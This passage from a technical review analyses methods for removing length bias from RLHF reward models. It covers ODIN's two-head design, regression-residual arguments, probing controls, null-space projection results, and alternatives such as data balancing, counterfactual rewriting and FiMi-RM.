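The orthogonality loss drives the dot product W_Q·W_L to zero, but this product leaves out Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, so the two heads' scores can still be correlated. Suppose four responses have hidden states (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1), with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_L = (0, 1). The heads are perpendicular, but each coordinate has a variance of 5 and the covariance between them is 3, so the scores correlate at 3/5 = 0.6.

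Changing the quality head to W_Q = (1, −0.6) makes the correlation zero, since 3 − 0.6·5 = 0, but the heads are no longer perpendicular. In general, zero correlation and perpendicular weights coincide only if multiplying by Σ keeps one of the weight vectors on the same line. Perpendicular weights are therefore weak evidence that the scores are separate.

Perpendicular weights also arise easily. In a space of about four thousand dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.016, so two randomly initialised heads start out almost perpendicular. Training can also produce perpendicular weights. In the collapsed networks that Andriopoulos and colleagues studied, the dot products between the last layer's weight vectors followed the square root of the targets' covariance matrix, with a constant subtracted from its diagonal, so uncorrelated targets gave perpendicular weights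 without an orthogonality loss. By the same formula, two targets of equal variance that correlate at 0.6 would get weight vectors with a cosine of at least one third. If reward models behave similarly, a length loss that decorrelates the two outputs would already push the weights towards a right angle. That may be why the orthogonality loss changed the measured correlations so little.

### Any two heads can become perpendicular

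A trainable network can satisfy the orthogonality loss without changing a single score. Let A be an invertible matrix. Replace every hidden state h with Ah and every head W with WA⁻¹. The scores stay the same because

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

For any two heads that do not lie on the same line, we can choose A so that the new heads are perpendicular. The simplest way is to make W_Q and W_L the first two rows of A and fill the remaining rows with any vectors that make A invertible. The first two coordinates of the new hidden state are then the two scores, and the new heads are (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …).

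This achieves little in the toy model from the first section, where the three responses had hidden states (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), with length first and quality second. If the length head is (1, 0) and the "quality" head is the fully biased (1, 1), the angle between them is 45 degrees. After the change of basis, the hidden states are (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), the quality head is (1, 0) and the length head is (0, 1). The heads are now perpendicular and have unit length, so weight normalization does not rule them out either. But the quality head still gives scores of 3, 5 and 4, so the longest response, which is also the worst, still beats the shortest.

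Normalization layers complicate this in a real transformer. A Llama model rescales its final vector to a fixed size before applying the head. Rotating the vector before the rescaling causes no error, but a rotation can't change the angle between two heads, so A has to stretch some directions more than others. If the stretching comes before the rescaling, the equivalence is only approximate, because each response's scores change by a different factor. In the toy model, the factors would be 0.71, 0.67 and 0.63. The layer also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain after rescaling, and suitable gains can do the stretching without this error.

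The covariance formula and the change of basis are elementary linear algebra and don't come from a published study of length heads. They show that the quality head can be as biased as before even when the orthogonality loss is zero, though not that gradient descent leads to this outcome. Evidence that quality has been separated from length therefore has to come from the scores.

### The quality head at the minimum of the length loss

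*ODIN* does not derive the reward that the quality head would produce if training succeeded completely on the scores. The derivation below uses only the definitions of the losses and is not taken from any paper.

Write s = r_Q + r_L for the total reward. At the minimum of the length loss, as the previous section showed, two conditions hold:

- r_L = a + bL with b > 0.
- Cov(r_Q, L) = 0.

The covariance of the total reward with length is therefore

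Cov(s, L) = Cov(r_Q, L) + b·Var(L) = b·Var(L),

which gives

b = Cov(s, L) / Var(L) and r_Q = s − a − bL.

This b is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression of the total reward on the token count. The quality score is, up to a constant, the residual of that regression, which is the part of the total reward that a linear function of length does not explain.

Regressing the biased toy scores of 3, 5 and 4 on their lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gives a slope of 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this length effect leaves 2.5, 4 and 2.5. The head (0.5, 1) gives the same scores, and the previous section showed that it incurs no penalty under the length loss. The true effect of length was one point per 100 tokens, but the fitted slope is half that because the longest of the three responses was also the worst.

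The length loss hardly restricts s. Any total reward that rises with length can be split in this way, provided that the transformer makes both s and L linearly decodable. The orthogonality loss doesn't prevent this split, because a change of basis can satisfy it. The ranking loss depends only on s, so the best s is the score that a single-head model would ideally learn. At the ideal minimum, the two-head method therefore gives the ordinary reward minus a fixed number of points per token, which is a linear length penalty whose size comes from a regression.

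Lamparth and colleagues come closest to this in print. They fit a weighted sum of features to the reward, and their standard form of bias mitigation subtracts one feature's term from the reward. In a footnote, they identify this with the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell partial-out, a standard result on removing one variable's contribution from a regression. With length as the only feature besides a constant, their operation gives the residual derived above. They also prove that the subtraction brings the fitted weight of length to exactly zero on the audit distribution, though not necessarily elsewhere. They list the architecture of *ODIN* among the methods that their definition is meant to cover, but they do not derive the link from its losses. Similarly, Liu and colleagues describe a length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to direct preference optimization as the same idea as in *ODIN*,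 without the correlation loss.

This makes it harder to accept *ODIN*'s explanation of why its method outperforms a linear length penalty. According to *ODIN*, such a penalty "can only remove linear correlation", whereas two-head training also eliminated the rank correlations. But when the relation between reward and length is roughly linear, subtracting a well-fitted regression line often brings rank correlations near zero too. If reward and length follow a joint normal distribution, for example, the residual is independent of length, so every kind of correlation between the residual and length is zero.

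*ODIN* subtracted α points per token during reinforcement learning and tried a handful of values for α, up to 0.001, rather than fitting it by regression. This improved the trade-off between response length and quality as judged by GPT-4, but by less than the length head did. The regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations of reward and length. With a correlation of 0.451 and, say, standard deviations of 1 point and 150 tokens, the slope would be 0.003 points per token, three times the largest penalty tried. *ODIN* does not give these standard deviations, so it is unclear whether the tested range included the right slope. The experiments may have compared one well-fitted penalty, the length head, with several poorly fitted ones.

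Actual training only approaches the ideal minimum:

- Each update estimates the correlation from a batch of 128 responses, so the slope it aims for varies from batch to batch.
- The loss treats chosen and rejected responses separately, so the residual formula holds within each group, possibly with a different line for each.
- The length loss and the ranking loss change the same layers at the same time. The length loss can therefore alter the features from which the model computes s, and 520 updates may not be enough for the effects to settle.

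A two-head model could perform better or worse than the regression residual for any of these reasons. Researchers could test this with little compute by subtracting the least-squares line from the single-head model's scores and measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. If the results matched the two-head model's 82.4% and 45.4%, the extra head would have contributed nothing beyond a regression.

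A straight-line fit also leaves any curved dependence on length in the reward. In the three-coordinate toy model, for example, the slope fitted to length's contribution is zero, so the quality head could keep the entire effect. Zhao and colleagues avoid this limitation by predicting the reward from length with a small non-linear network instead of a line. They train the network with Pearson correlation, but only to align its prediction with the reward, so the relation between length and reward can have any shape.

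The claim that discarding the length head leaves pure quality therefore fails even in the ideal case. But if the length head tracks length as it was trained to, the results still show that one network can carry a linear length signal alongside a quality signal and lose at most about a point of accuracy. This is useful to know because the two signals might have competed for the same features.

### Controls that would separate finding from building

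The most direct control is to train an ordinary single-head reward model, freeze its transformer weights, and then train only W_Q and W_L with the losses of *ODIN*. These heads have about eight thousand weights in total, and training them can't change the hidden states. If the length head predicted token counts on new responses, the ordinary reward model must have encoded length linearly. Repeating the test on the language model the reward model started from would show whether preference training had introduced that encoding.

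Probes fitted before and after two-head training would reveal more, especially if one probe is linear and another is not:

| Linear probe before | Non-linear probe before | Linear probe after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | accurate | The linear direction was already there |
| inaccurate | accurate | accurate | The information was there, and training made it linear |
| inaccurate | inaccurate | accurate | Training brought length into the final hidden state |

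Zhou and Srikumar's result for prepositions in the smallest BERT belongs in the middle row. *ODIN* gives none of the three entries for length.

An accurate probe may have learned the task by itself, so its accuracy needs a baseline. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this baseline as a check on high probe accuracy.

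Hewitt and Liang tested probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on a control task with random labels. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and reduced its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

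A length head trained together with the transformer is in effect a probe with seven billion weights. To test how much it can learn without an earlier encoding, researchers could assign +1 or −1 to every word at random and train the head to predict the total over each response, redrawing the signs if the total correlates with length. The model can compute this total for any text, but there is no reason for it to represent the total before training. Independent random numbers for each response would not work as targets, since no model can predict them for new responses. If a head trained on the totals for the same 520 updates predicted them on new responses as well as the length head predicts length, the length head's success would not be evidence that length was already encoded. If it did much worse, something already in the model probably made length easier to learn. Training only the top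 layer or two would be an intermediate test, similar to reducing the probe's hidden layer.

Two objections to control tasks also apply here. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that memorises each word's label, which makes the task unlike a natural language task. The signed total also needs such a table, while length needs only a count, so part of any gap between the two heads would reflect the difficulty of the target. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the pretrained model was replaced by one with random weights, so performance on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. Researchers should therefore also train both heads on a randomly initialised transformer and include harder targets that people would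 recognise, such as the number of distinct words.

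## What do tests on frozen reward models show about how length is encoded?

Training may have created the length direction in *ODIN*'s reward model. Fitting a classifier to a frozen reward model avoids this doubt because the reward model doesn't change. Fein and colleagues did this with five ordinary reward models, using iterative null-space projection. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced that method in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove attributes such as gender from the vectors that represent a text.

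### Fitting, projecting out and fitting again

The procedure starts from the final hidden states of two labelled groups, here long and short responses.

1. Fit a linear classifier that tells the groups apart, and record its AUC. Its weights, scaled to unit norm, give a direction u.
2. Project u out of every hidden state.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains and record its AUC.
4. Repeat until the classifier does no better than chance.

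In the toy model whose two coordinates were length and quality, the classifier would learn the direction (1, 0). Projecting out that direction removes length, so a new classifier can use only quality. If quality is unrelated to length, the new classifier's AUC is 0.5.

Fein and colleagues use logistic regression and report the AUC before and after one projection. Given enough data, logistic regression does no better than guessing if and only if long and short responses have the same average hidden state. If the AUC falls to chance after one projection, the entire difference between those averages therefore lay along u.

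This finding is weaker than the claim that length is a single direction. The averages of two groups always differ by one vector, so removing one direction can always make them equal, however the model encodes length. A collapse shows only that the classifier used that direction.

Length can occupy a single direction even if the AUC stays above chance after the projection. In the toy model, the first coordinate was length plus quality and the second was quality alone. Suppose length is +1 for long responses and −1 for short ones, and quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier learns the direction (1, −1), which cancels quality and separates the groups perfectly. What remains after the projection is proportional to length plus twice the quality. A second classifier reaches an AUC of 0.76 on this remainder, even though the model's only length signal moves the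 hidden state along a single direction.

### The five reward models

Three of the models are from the Skywork family and share a training recipe but start from different language models. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the Allen Institute's model from the first section, and DeBERTa is an older, smaller reward model from OpenAssistant. The table shows the AUC before and after one projection.

| Reward model | Length | Sycophancy | Style |
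|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

A linear classifier separates long from short responses almost perfectly in four of the five models. Projecting out one direction reduces the classifier to chance on AllenAI-Llama-8B, but leaves much of the length signal in the two Qwen models. Fein and colleagues suggest that the smaller one, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, encodes length along several directions. But the toy calculation above gave almost the same pair of values, 1.00 and 0.76, with only one length signal, so overlap between length and other features would explain the result equally well.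 The classifier may also have found a slightly wrong direction, in which case the projection would miss part of the length signal.

A model's AUC for length does not indicate how much its reward depends on length. DeBERTa has the lowest AUC for length and by far the largest length bias. It prefers a correct math solution to a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution is concise and 83.7% of the time when it is verbose. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which has an AUC of 0.999, making the correct solution verbose lowers the rate from 75.2% to 67.7%, a smaller bias that favors concise solutions.

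Fein and colleagues class length, expressed uncertainty and answer position as "low-complexity" biases, and sycophancy and style as "high-complexity" ones. They present the AUCs as independent evidence for this division, but the drop after one projection does not divide the biases this way. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the projection removes 90% of the classifier's advantage over chance for style and only 46% for length. The AUCs before any projection are better evidence for the division, but the categories still overlap. Before projection, answer position has an AUC of 0.653 in DeBERTa and 0.642 in Skywork-Llama-8B, lower than style in both models.

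The low AUCs for sycophancy don't show that agreement is harder to read from the hidden state than length. In both groups of the sycophancy test, the reward model agrees with the user, who is wrong in one group and right in the other, so the classifier has to tell whether the user was correct. A test comparable to the length test would compare agreeing responses with disagreeing ones.

Elsewhere in the paper, Fein and colleagues claim only that their categories describe "which biases yield to a linear first-order fix" and leave open whether a bias is strictly linear in the geometry of the hidden space. The AUCs support this narrower claim better.

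### Could the classifier have memorized the labels?

In a high-dimensional space, an AUC of 1 is easy to get on the examples used for fitting. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a flat boundary in d dimensions can produce every possible labelling of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points, if the points are in general position. In a plane, general position means that no three points lie on one line. A straight line can then split three points in all 8 possible ways, four points in 14 of 16 ways and six points in 32 of 64.

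The hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of 4,097 responses. If researchers fitted one to 500 long and 500 short responses without restricting its weights, it could reach an AUC of 1 on those responses even if the labels were random.

Fein and colleagues do not say in describing the test whether the AUCs come from held-out responses, or how many responses there were. The values suggest that the responses were held out. One projection removes only one of 4,096 dimensions, so a classifier could still memorize its fitting data almost as easily. On a thousand fitted examples, the AUC would have stayed near 1, but for AllenAI-Llama-8B it fell to 0.509. Two of the sycophancy AUCs, 0.378 and 0.455, are well below chance. That almost never happens when a classifier is tested on its own fitting data, because reversing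 the sign of its weights would raise the AUC.

The number of responses matters most for the AUCs after the projection. If a classifier cannot tell n long held-out responses from n short ones, its AUC still varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n), which is 0.018 for 500 responses per group and 0.058 for 50. The AUC of 0.587 for Skywork-Llama-8B would be clear evidence of remaining length information with 500 responses per group, but weak evidence with 50. The AUC of 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is far from chance in both cases.

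Small test sets could also explain the values below chance, which Fein and colleagues consider consistent with a redundant encoding. With 50 responses per group, 0.378 is only about two standard deviations below 0.5, which is not surprising among ten sycophancy values.

### Token count or wordiness?

If the AUCs are sound, the hidden states separate two particular groups of texts. Fein and colleagues built these groups from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They had the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and drew one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then gave each correct solution back to the same model and asked for a much more verbose version, two to three times as long, with the same answer. The prompt asked for more explanation, every step in detail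 and additional context. These rewrites averaged 477 words.

Both versions answer the same question, give the same answer and come from the same model, so the classifier cannot be separating them by topic, correctness or authorship. But the rewrites differ from the originals in more than length. They explain more and pack less information into each sentence, and the model wrote them by editing a finished solution instead of solving a problem. It may also have ended them differently, for instance with a summary, and the classifier reads the hidden state at the last token. A single consistent difference of this kind would be enough for an AUC of 1. The label Fein and colleagues give the direction, "Length / Verbosity", does not distinguish between the two.

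In the same paper, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction for open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, this time without rewriting any responses. They used a small Llama model to sample 64 responses to each of 293 instructions, then contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. These responses differ only as much as the model's own samples do, although the longer ones probably also contain more detail. Fein and colleagues built the new direction because the data used to build a direction matter in open-ended settings. If the direction from the math solutions had captured only token count, it should have worked for these instructions too. The angle between the two directions would show how much they share, but the paper does not report it.

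Because the two groups are so far apart in length, comparing them also can't show whether the model encodes a graded count or only a flag for long solutions. RewardBench 2, a test set with many kinds of prompt, provides some indirect evidence about the lengths in between. Fein and colleagues projected the math direction p out of the hidden states and plotted the change in each response's score against its length. The change equals −(w·p)(p·h), and w·p is the same for every response, so the plot also shows how the reading p·h varies with length.

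In Skywork-Llama-8B, the change grew roughly linearly with length. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it stayed small up to about 2,000 characters and increased beyond that. That threshold, perhaps 350 words, falls between the lengths of the concise and verbose math solutions, so the direction may partly mark whether a response is long. In both models, the direction follows length on texts unrelated to the math rewrites, which is evidence against the idea that it detects only a habit of the rewriting model. However, the plots pool responses to different prompts, and prompts that call for longer answers differ in many other ways.

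### Heads and directions for verbosity

The most direct control proposed in the previous section was to freeze an ordinary reward model and train only new heads on it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did something close to this for verbosity in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. To build their reward model, ArmoRM, they froze the transformer of an ordinary reward model based on Llama-3 8B, saved its final hidden states and fitted a linear regression from those states to each of 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

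The verbosity ratings come from HelpSteer, a dataset of about 35,000 responses that some 200 annotators in the United States rated from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear verbosity head to a frozen reward model but do not report how well it predicts these ratings, so we do not know whether it works well.

ArmoRM uses the head to correct the others. Wang and colleagues found that most of the other objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. They adjust each objective's score r_i to

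r_i′ = r_i − λ_i·r_verbose,

and choose λ_i so that r_i′ has no correlation with r_verbose on a reference dataset. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the slope of a regression of r_i on r_verbose, just as the ideal length head in *ODIN* yields the residual of a regression on token count. Wang and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, for which no such formula exists, so λ_i has to be found by search. A small additional network then reads the prompt and decides how much weight each corrected objective gets in the final score.

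Because r_i and r_verbose are both linear in h, the corrected objective is also linear in h, with weights w_i − λ_i·w_verbose. The subtraction removes the correlation with predicted verbosity but may still leave a correlation with length. As an invented example, suppose an objective has a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with both predicted verbosity and token count, and these two correlate at 0.7. After the subtraction, the objective still correlates at 0.17 with token count.

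Rated verbosity is also different from length. Annotators may well find a 60-word reply to a yes-or-no question more verbose than a 400-word essay, so even a head that predicted verbosity ratings perfectly would not show that token count is linearly decodable. *Do Reward Models Encode What Their Labels Claim*, an audit of ArmoRM's heads posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that a head's name is not enough to tell whether the head can be audited.

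ArmoRM provides evidence that a frozen hidden state can hold information that the original reward head does not use. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better response first, the original model scored 83.6 and ArmoRM scored 89.0 with the same frozen transformer. Part of the gain may come from the nonlinear network that weights the objectives and from the additional training data.

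*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, examined a verbosity direction in ArmoRM and in an earlier Skywork model, also built on Llama-3.1 8B. Nadaf computed directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts and measured the cosine between each direction and the reward head's weights. The cosine for verbosity was 0.323 in the Skywork model, about twenty times the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and −0.052 in ArmoRM.

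Skywork's cosine for verbosity may not show that the reward uses verbosity, because all six concepts had similar cosines, from 0.245 to 0.340. Confidence (0.261) and hedging (0.245) are near opposites, so their directions should be roughly opposite, yet both cosines are positive. The contrasting pairs probably share some other difference that gives every direction a common component, and the cosine for verbosity may mostly reflect that component.

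Nadaf also added multiples of each direction v to the model's internal vectors and recorded the change in the score. In the Skywork model the results were clean straight lines, which Nadaf interprets as a strong signal that the model represents the concept locally as a linear direction. But a linear reward head gives a straight line for every direction that is added just before it, including a random one:

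w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The slope is then proportional to the cosine when the directions have equal norm. Nadaf's results fit this closely, since the slopes are between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine for all six concepts. The straight lines therefore provide little information beyond the cosines, and they do not show that the score changes linearly as a response gains tokens.

In the library's direct test of length bias, the Skywork model scored the longer version of a response lower, although moving along the verbosity direction raised the score. This may mean that the verbosity direction does not represent length, but the test used only three pairs of responses, as Nadaf acknowledges.

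### Counts on a curve

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) doubt that the hidden state contains a precise token count. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, they train a reward model against a small network trained to detect length in the reward model's final hidden states. They call predicting the exact number of tokens "very challenging", so the small network predicts only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

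They offer no measurements for this remark, and an exact count is a strict standard. If lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens and a linear probe's errors have a standard deviation of 30, the probe almost never predicts the exact length, but its predictions still explain 96% of the variance. The length loss in *ODIN* requires only a high correlation, so both papers can be right.

Li and colleagues use a non-linear detector. If linear and non-linear detectors both predict length poorly, the hidden state probably lacks the information. If only the non-linear detector predicts it well, that would suggest that length lies on a curve.

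In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. They found that the hidden states for successive counts lie along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, so the direction from one count to the next changes as the count rises. Further processing arranges the model's estimates so that a flat boundary separates the places where the line should break from those where it should continue.

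A linear probe can decode length well even when the hidden state follows a curve of this kind, so high probe accuracy doesn't rule out a curve. Suppose the hidden state moves steadily along a half circle as length rises from its minimum to its maximum. If all lengths are equally common, the best weighted sum of the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.99 with length. On a full circle, the correlation falls to 0.78. On the half circle, projecting out the direction that the probe uses leaves the other coordinate, which is largest for medium lengths and zero at the minimum and maximum. A reward head could still use that coordinate to favor medium-length responses.

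Counts can also be spread over many features. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a self-published study, repeated the line-breaking experiment on openly available language models. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded most strongly near one position in the line and more weakly on either side of it.

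Comparing two groups may reveal little about such an encoding. In an extreme case, the hidden state has four coordinates, each of which is 1 for a single length (100, 200, 300 or 400 tokens) and 0 for the others. No coordinate is a graded count, but the weights (100, 200, 300, 400) recover the count exactly, so length is linearly decodable. In one round of iterative null-space projection on responses of 100 and 400 tokens, the classifier learns the direction (−1, 0, 0, 1). Projecting it out moves both groups to (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), so the AUC falls from 1 to 0.5, as it nearly did for AllenAI-Llama-8B. But responses of 200 and 300 tokens have not moved, and a linear classifier can still separate them perfectly.

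Whether reward models encode length like this is an open question. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs a precise character count to break a line in the right place, but a reward model doesn't need to distinguish 300 tokens from 301. Its training favors only as much information about length as helps predict which response a judge prefers, and a coarse signal may be enough for that. However, a reward model starts from a language model, so it could inherit a curved count even if that count does little to improve its predictions.

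## What do other ways of training length out of the reward show?

A length head is one of several ways to keep length out of a reward. Most of the others adjust how the score changes with length, which is separate from how the hidden state encodes length. In the three-coordinate toy model from the first section, for example, the token count was linearly decodable, but its contribution to the score rose and then fell.

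A curved effect is therefore no evidence against a linear encoding. But a linear head can't add a curve of its own, so if the score follows a curve in length at fixed quality, some direction in the hidden space follows that curve too. A straight-line effect implies that the token count is at least roughly decodable, since the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state that rises in proportion to length, though it also varies with everything else it measures.

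### Balancing the training pairs

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried changing the data so that length no longer predicted which response was chosen. Bu, Huo and colleagues tried the same method again in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). They group pairs by how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one, in bins 10 tokens wide, and make the distribution symmetric around zero. For example, if the chosen response is 11 to 20 tokens longer in 600 pairs and 11 to 20 tokens shorter in 400, dropping 200 of the 600 makes the two bins equal.

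Bu and colleagues used WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and started their reward model from Vicuna-7B. Balancing the data moved the Spearman correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.11 and lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1%. The correlation may have turned negative because balancing forces the total effect of length on the labels to zero. If fuller answers often win because of their content, the effect of length at fixed content has to be negative in the balanced data to cancel that out, and the reward model can learn a bias towards short answers. Training a policy against this reward shortened its average answer from 198 tokens to 125, while training against the ordinary reward lengthened it to 261.

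Balancing does not assume that length has a linear effect. On balanced pairs, no rule based only on the difference in length can beat chance, but the pairs can still favor a particular length. Suppose that a 200-token answer beats a 100-token one in one pair and a 300-token one in another. The winner is 100 tokens longer in the first pair and 100 tokens shorter in the second, so the data are balanced, yet a reward that peaks at 200 tokens predicts both winners.

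Balance on one dataset also may not carry over to another. The model trained on balanced WebGPT pairs had a correlation of 0.32 on dialogues from Anthropic, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary model.

### Rewriting one side of a pair

Length and content change together in natural text, so dropping pairs cannot separate them. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create responses that vary only one. They took 50,000 pairs whose preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant, about 470,000 of each. Content-fixed variants change the length but keep the meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler, while length-fixed variants change the content, such as a specific detail, without changing the length.

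Kim and colleagues use the content-fixed variants to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. They replace A with a variant A′ that has the same meaning but is about as long as B. If the model now prefers B, length was the likely reason for its first choice. They classify a pair as length-biased if more than half of such comparisons flip, and 47% of pairs met this criterion with their reference reward model. The flips are evidence that the reward depends on length when content is fixed, but they do not show the shape of that dependence. Measuring the shape would require the change in score per added token, which Kim and colleagues do not report.

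For every flip, they add the pair (A′, B) to the training data with B as the winner. They also add pairs in which a response beats a degraded version of itself that has the same length. No person compared A′ with B, so the label on the first kind of pair is only as reliable as the reference model's judgment.

They tested the result on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots, using only pairs in which people preferred the much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with the voters in 24.9% of these pairs. After training on the 412,286 new pairs, it agreed in 49.3%.

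Kim and colleagues present this as robustness to length, but random guessing would score 50%. The retrained model was also close to chance on RewardBench, where its accuracy was between 49.1% and 52.9% on the four categories. On the chat category, it had fallen from 71.8% to 49.1%. A reward model that had lost both its length bias and its ability to judge quality would produce the same figures.

The policies are better evidence that the retrained reward still tracks quality to some extent. A policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama-2-7B-chat, up from 19.0% with the original reward, and its responses were 45% shorter. Brevity alone does not explain the gain, because a policy trained with a two-head reward wrote even shorter responses and reached only 12.2%.

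Kim and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains adapters instead of the full weights. Agreement with the Chatbot Arena voters stayed at 24.8%, and every RewardBench category stayed within 1.5 points of its original score, so the LoRA training probably changed the model very little in any respect. The unchanged agreement therefore isn't strong evidence that length is too entangled with the rest of the model for a small update to remove.

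### Giving length a model of its own

Shen and colleagues don't use token counts, which the length head in *ODIN* learns from. In their product-of-experts model, two reward models read each response, a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a biased expert with 560 million. Training multiplies their outputs and applies the ranking loss to the product. Multiplying outputs amounts to adding their logarithms, so the combination resembles the sum of two scores in *ODIN*. Shen and colleagues discard the biased expert before policy training, as *ODIN* does with its length head.

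Shen and colleagues steer the biased expert towards length by handicapping it, not by adding a term to the loss. The expert is small, and it trains at a higher learning rate, which they expect to favor coarse patterns. They also add random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the input. The noise obscures what the words mean but doesn't change how many there are, so length is one of the few clues the expert can still use.

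The biased expert is a whole transformer, so it can capture an effect of length that is curved or varies with the prompt. It can also capture other simple features that belong in a measure of quality. What it learns is not evidence of how the main expert encodes length, because the two share no hidden state.

Li and colleagues retrained the product-of-experts model on Llama-3.1-8B and used it to train a policy. The separate expert brought no visible benefit, at least in this setting. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the policy scored 63.1, compared with 62.8 before training and 63.3 for a policy trained against a public Skywork reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 11.4%, compared with 13.2% for the Skywork-trained policy.

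Bu and colleagues return to two heads on one transformer and add a third, the prompt analyzer, which reads only the prompt x and outputs a weight p(x). The reward is

r = r_Q + p(x)·r_L.

They call the method adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). It keeps the length loss and orthogonality loss of *ODIN*, applies the ranking loss to the total reward, and adds a ranking loss for each head alone. The main difference is that ALBM keeps the length head in the reward after training. If r_L tracks the token count, length still has a linear effect within each prompt, but the slope differs between prompts. For example, if r_L rises by 1 point per 100 tokens and has a weight of 0.5 for an open-ended question and 0.1 for a factual one, 100 extra tokens would add 0.5 points to the reward for the first and 0.1 for the second.

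The table shows the results on WebGPT.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correct when chosen is longer | Correct when chosen is shorter | Spearman correlation with length | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 | 72–74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 | 46–48% |
| Two heads | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 | 47–49% |
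| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 | 58–61% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies. Its values are ranges because Bu and colleagues do not report the share of test pairs in which the longer answer won, and the four rows imply different shares, from 50% to 61%. The reported figures are therefore not fully consistent, but the differences in the last column are much larger than this uncertainty.

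Balancing and the two-head design both overcorrected, leaving the model with a slight preference for shorter answers. ALBM still picks the longer answer about as often as the annotators did, or a little more often. Its pooled correlation is near zero, the closest of the four, yet it clearly prefers longer answers within pairs. The same combination appeared in the original test of *ODIN*.

ALBM was more accurate than the other two corrections on every model and dataset that Bu and colleagues tried. But it did not always beat the ordinary single-head reward model, and was 1.2 points less accurate with Llama-3-8B as the starting model and 0.3 points less accurate with Vicuna-13B.

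### Fitting the curve

Zhao and colleagues first let the bias develop and then measure its shape. Their method, FiMi-RM, divides one pass over the training data into three stages:

1. For 480 steps, they train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. For 240 steps, they freeze it and train a network of about 6,400 weights to predict the score from the token count alone. The network receives the count as 32 sine and cosine values, which lets it draw almost any curve.
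3. For the last 218 steps, the two models take turns, eight steps each. The small network keeps following the current reward, and the reward model trains on the ranking loss plus a penalty, |ρ(r, r̂)|, where r̂ is the score that the small network predicts.

The curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reward model's length bias is non-linear.

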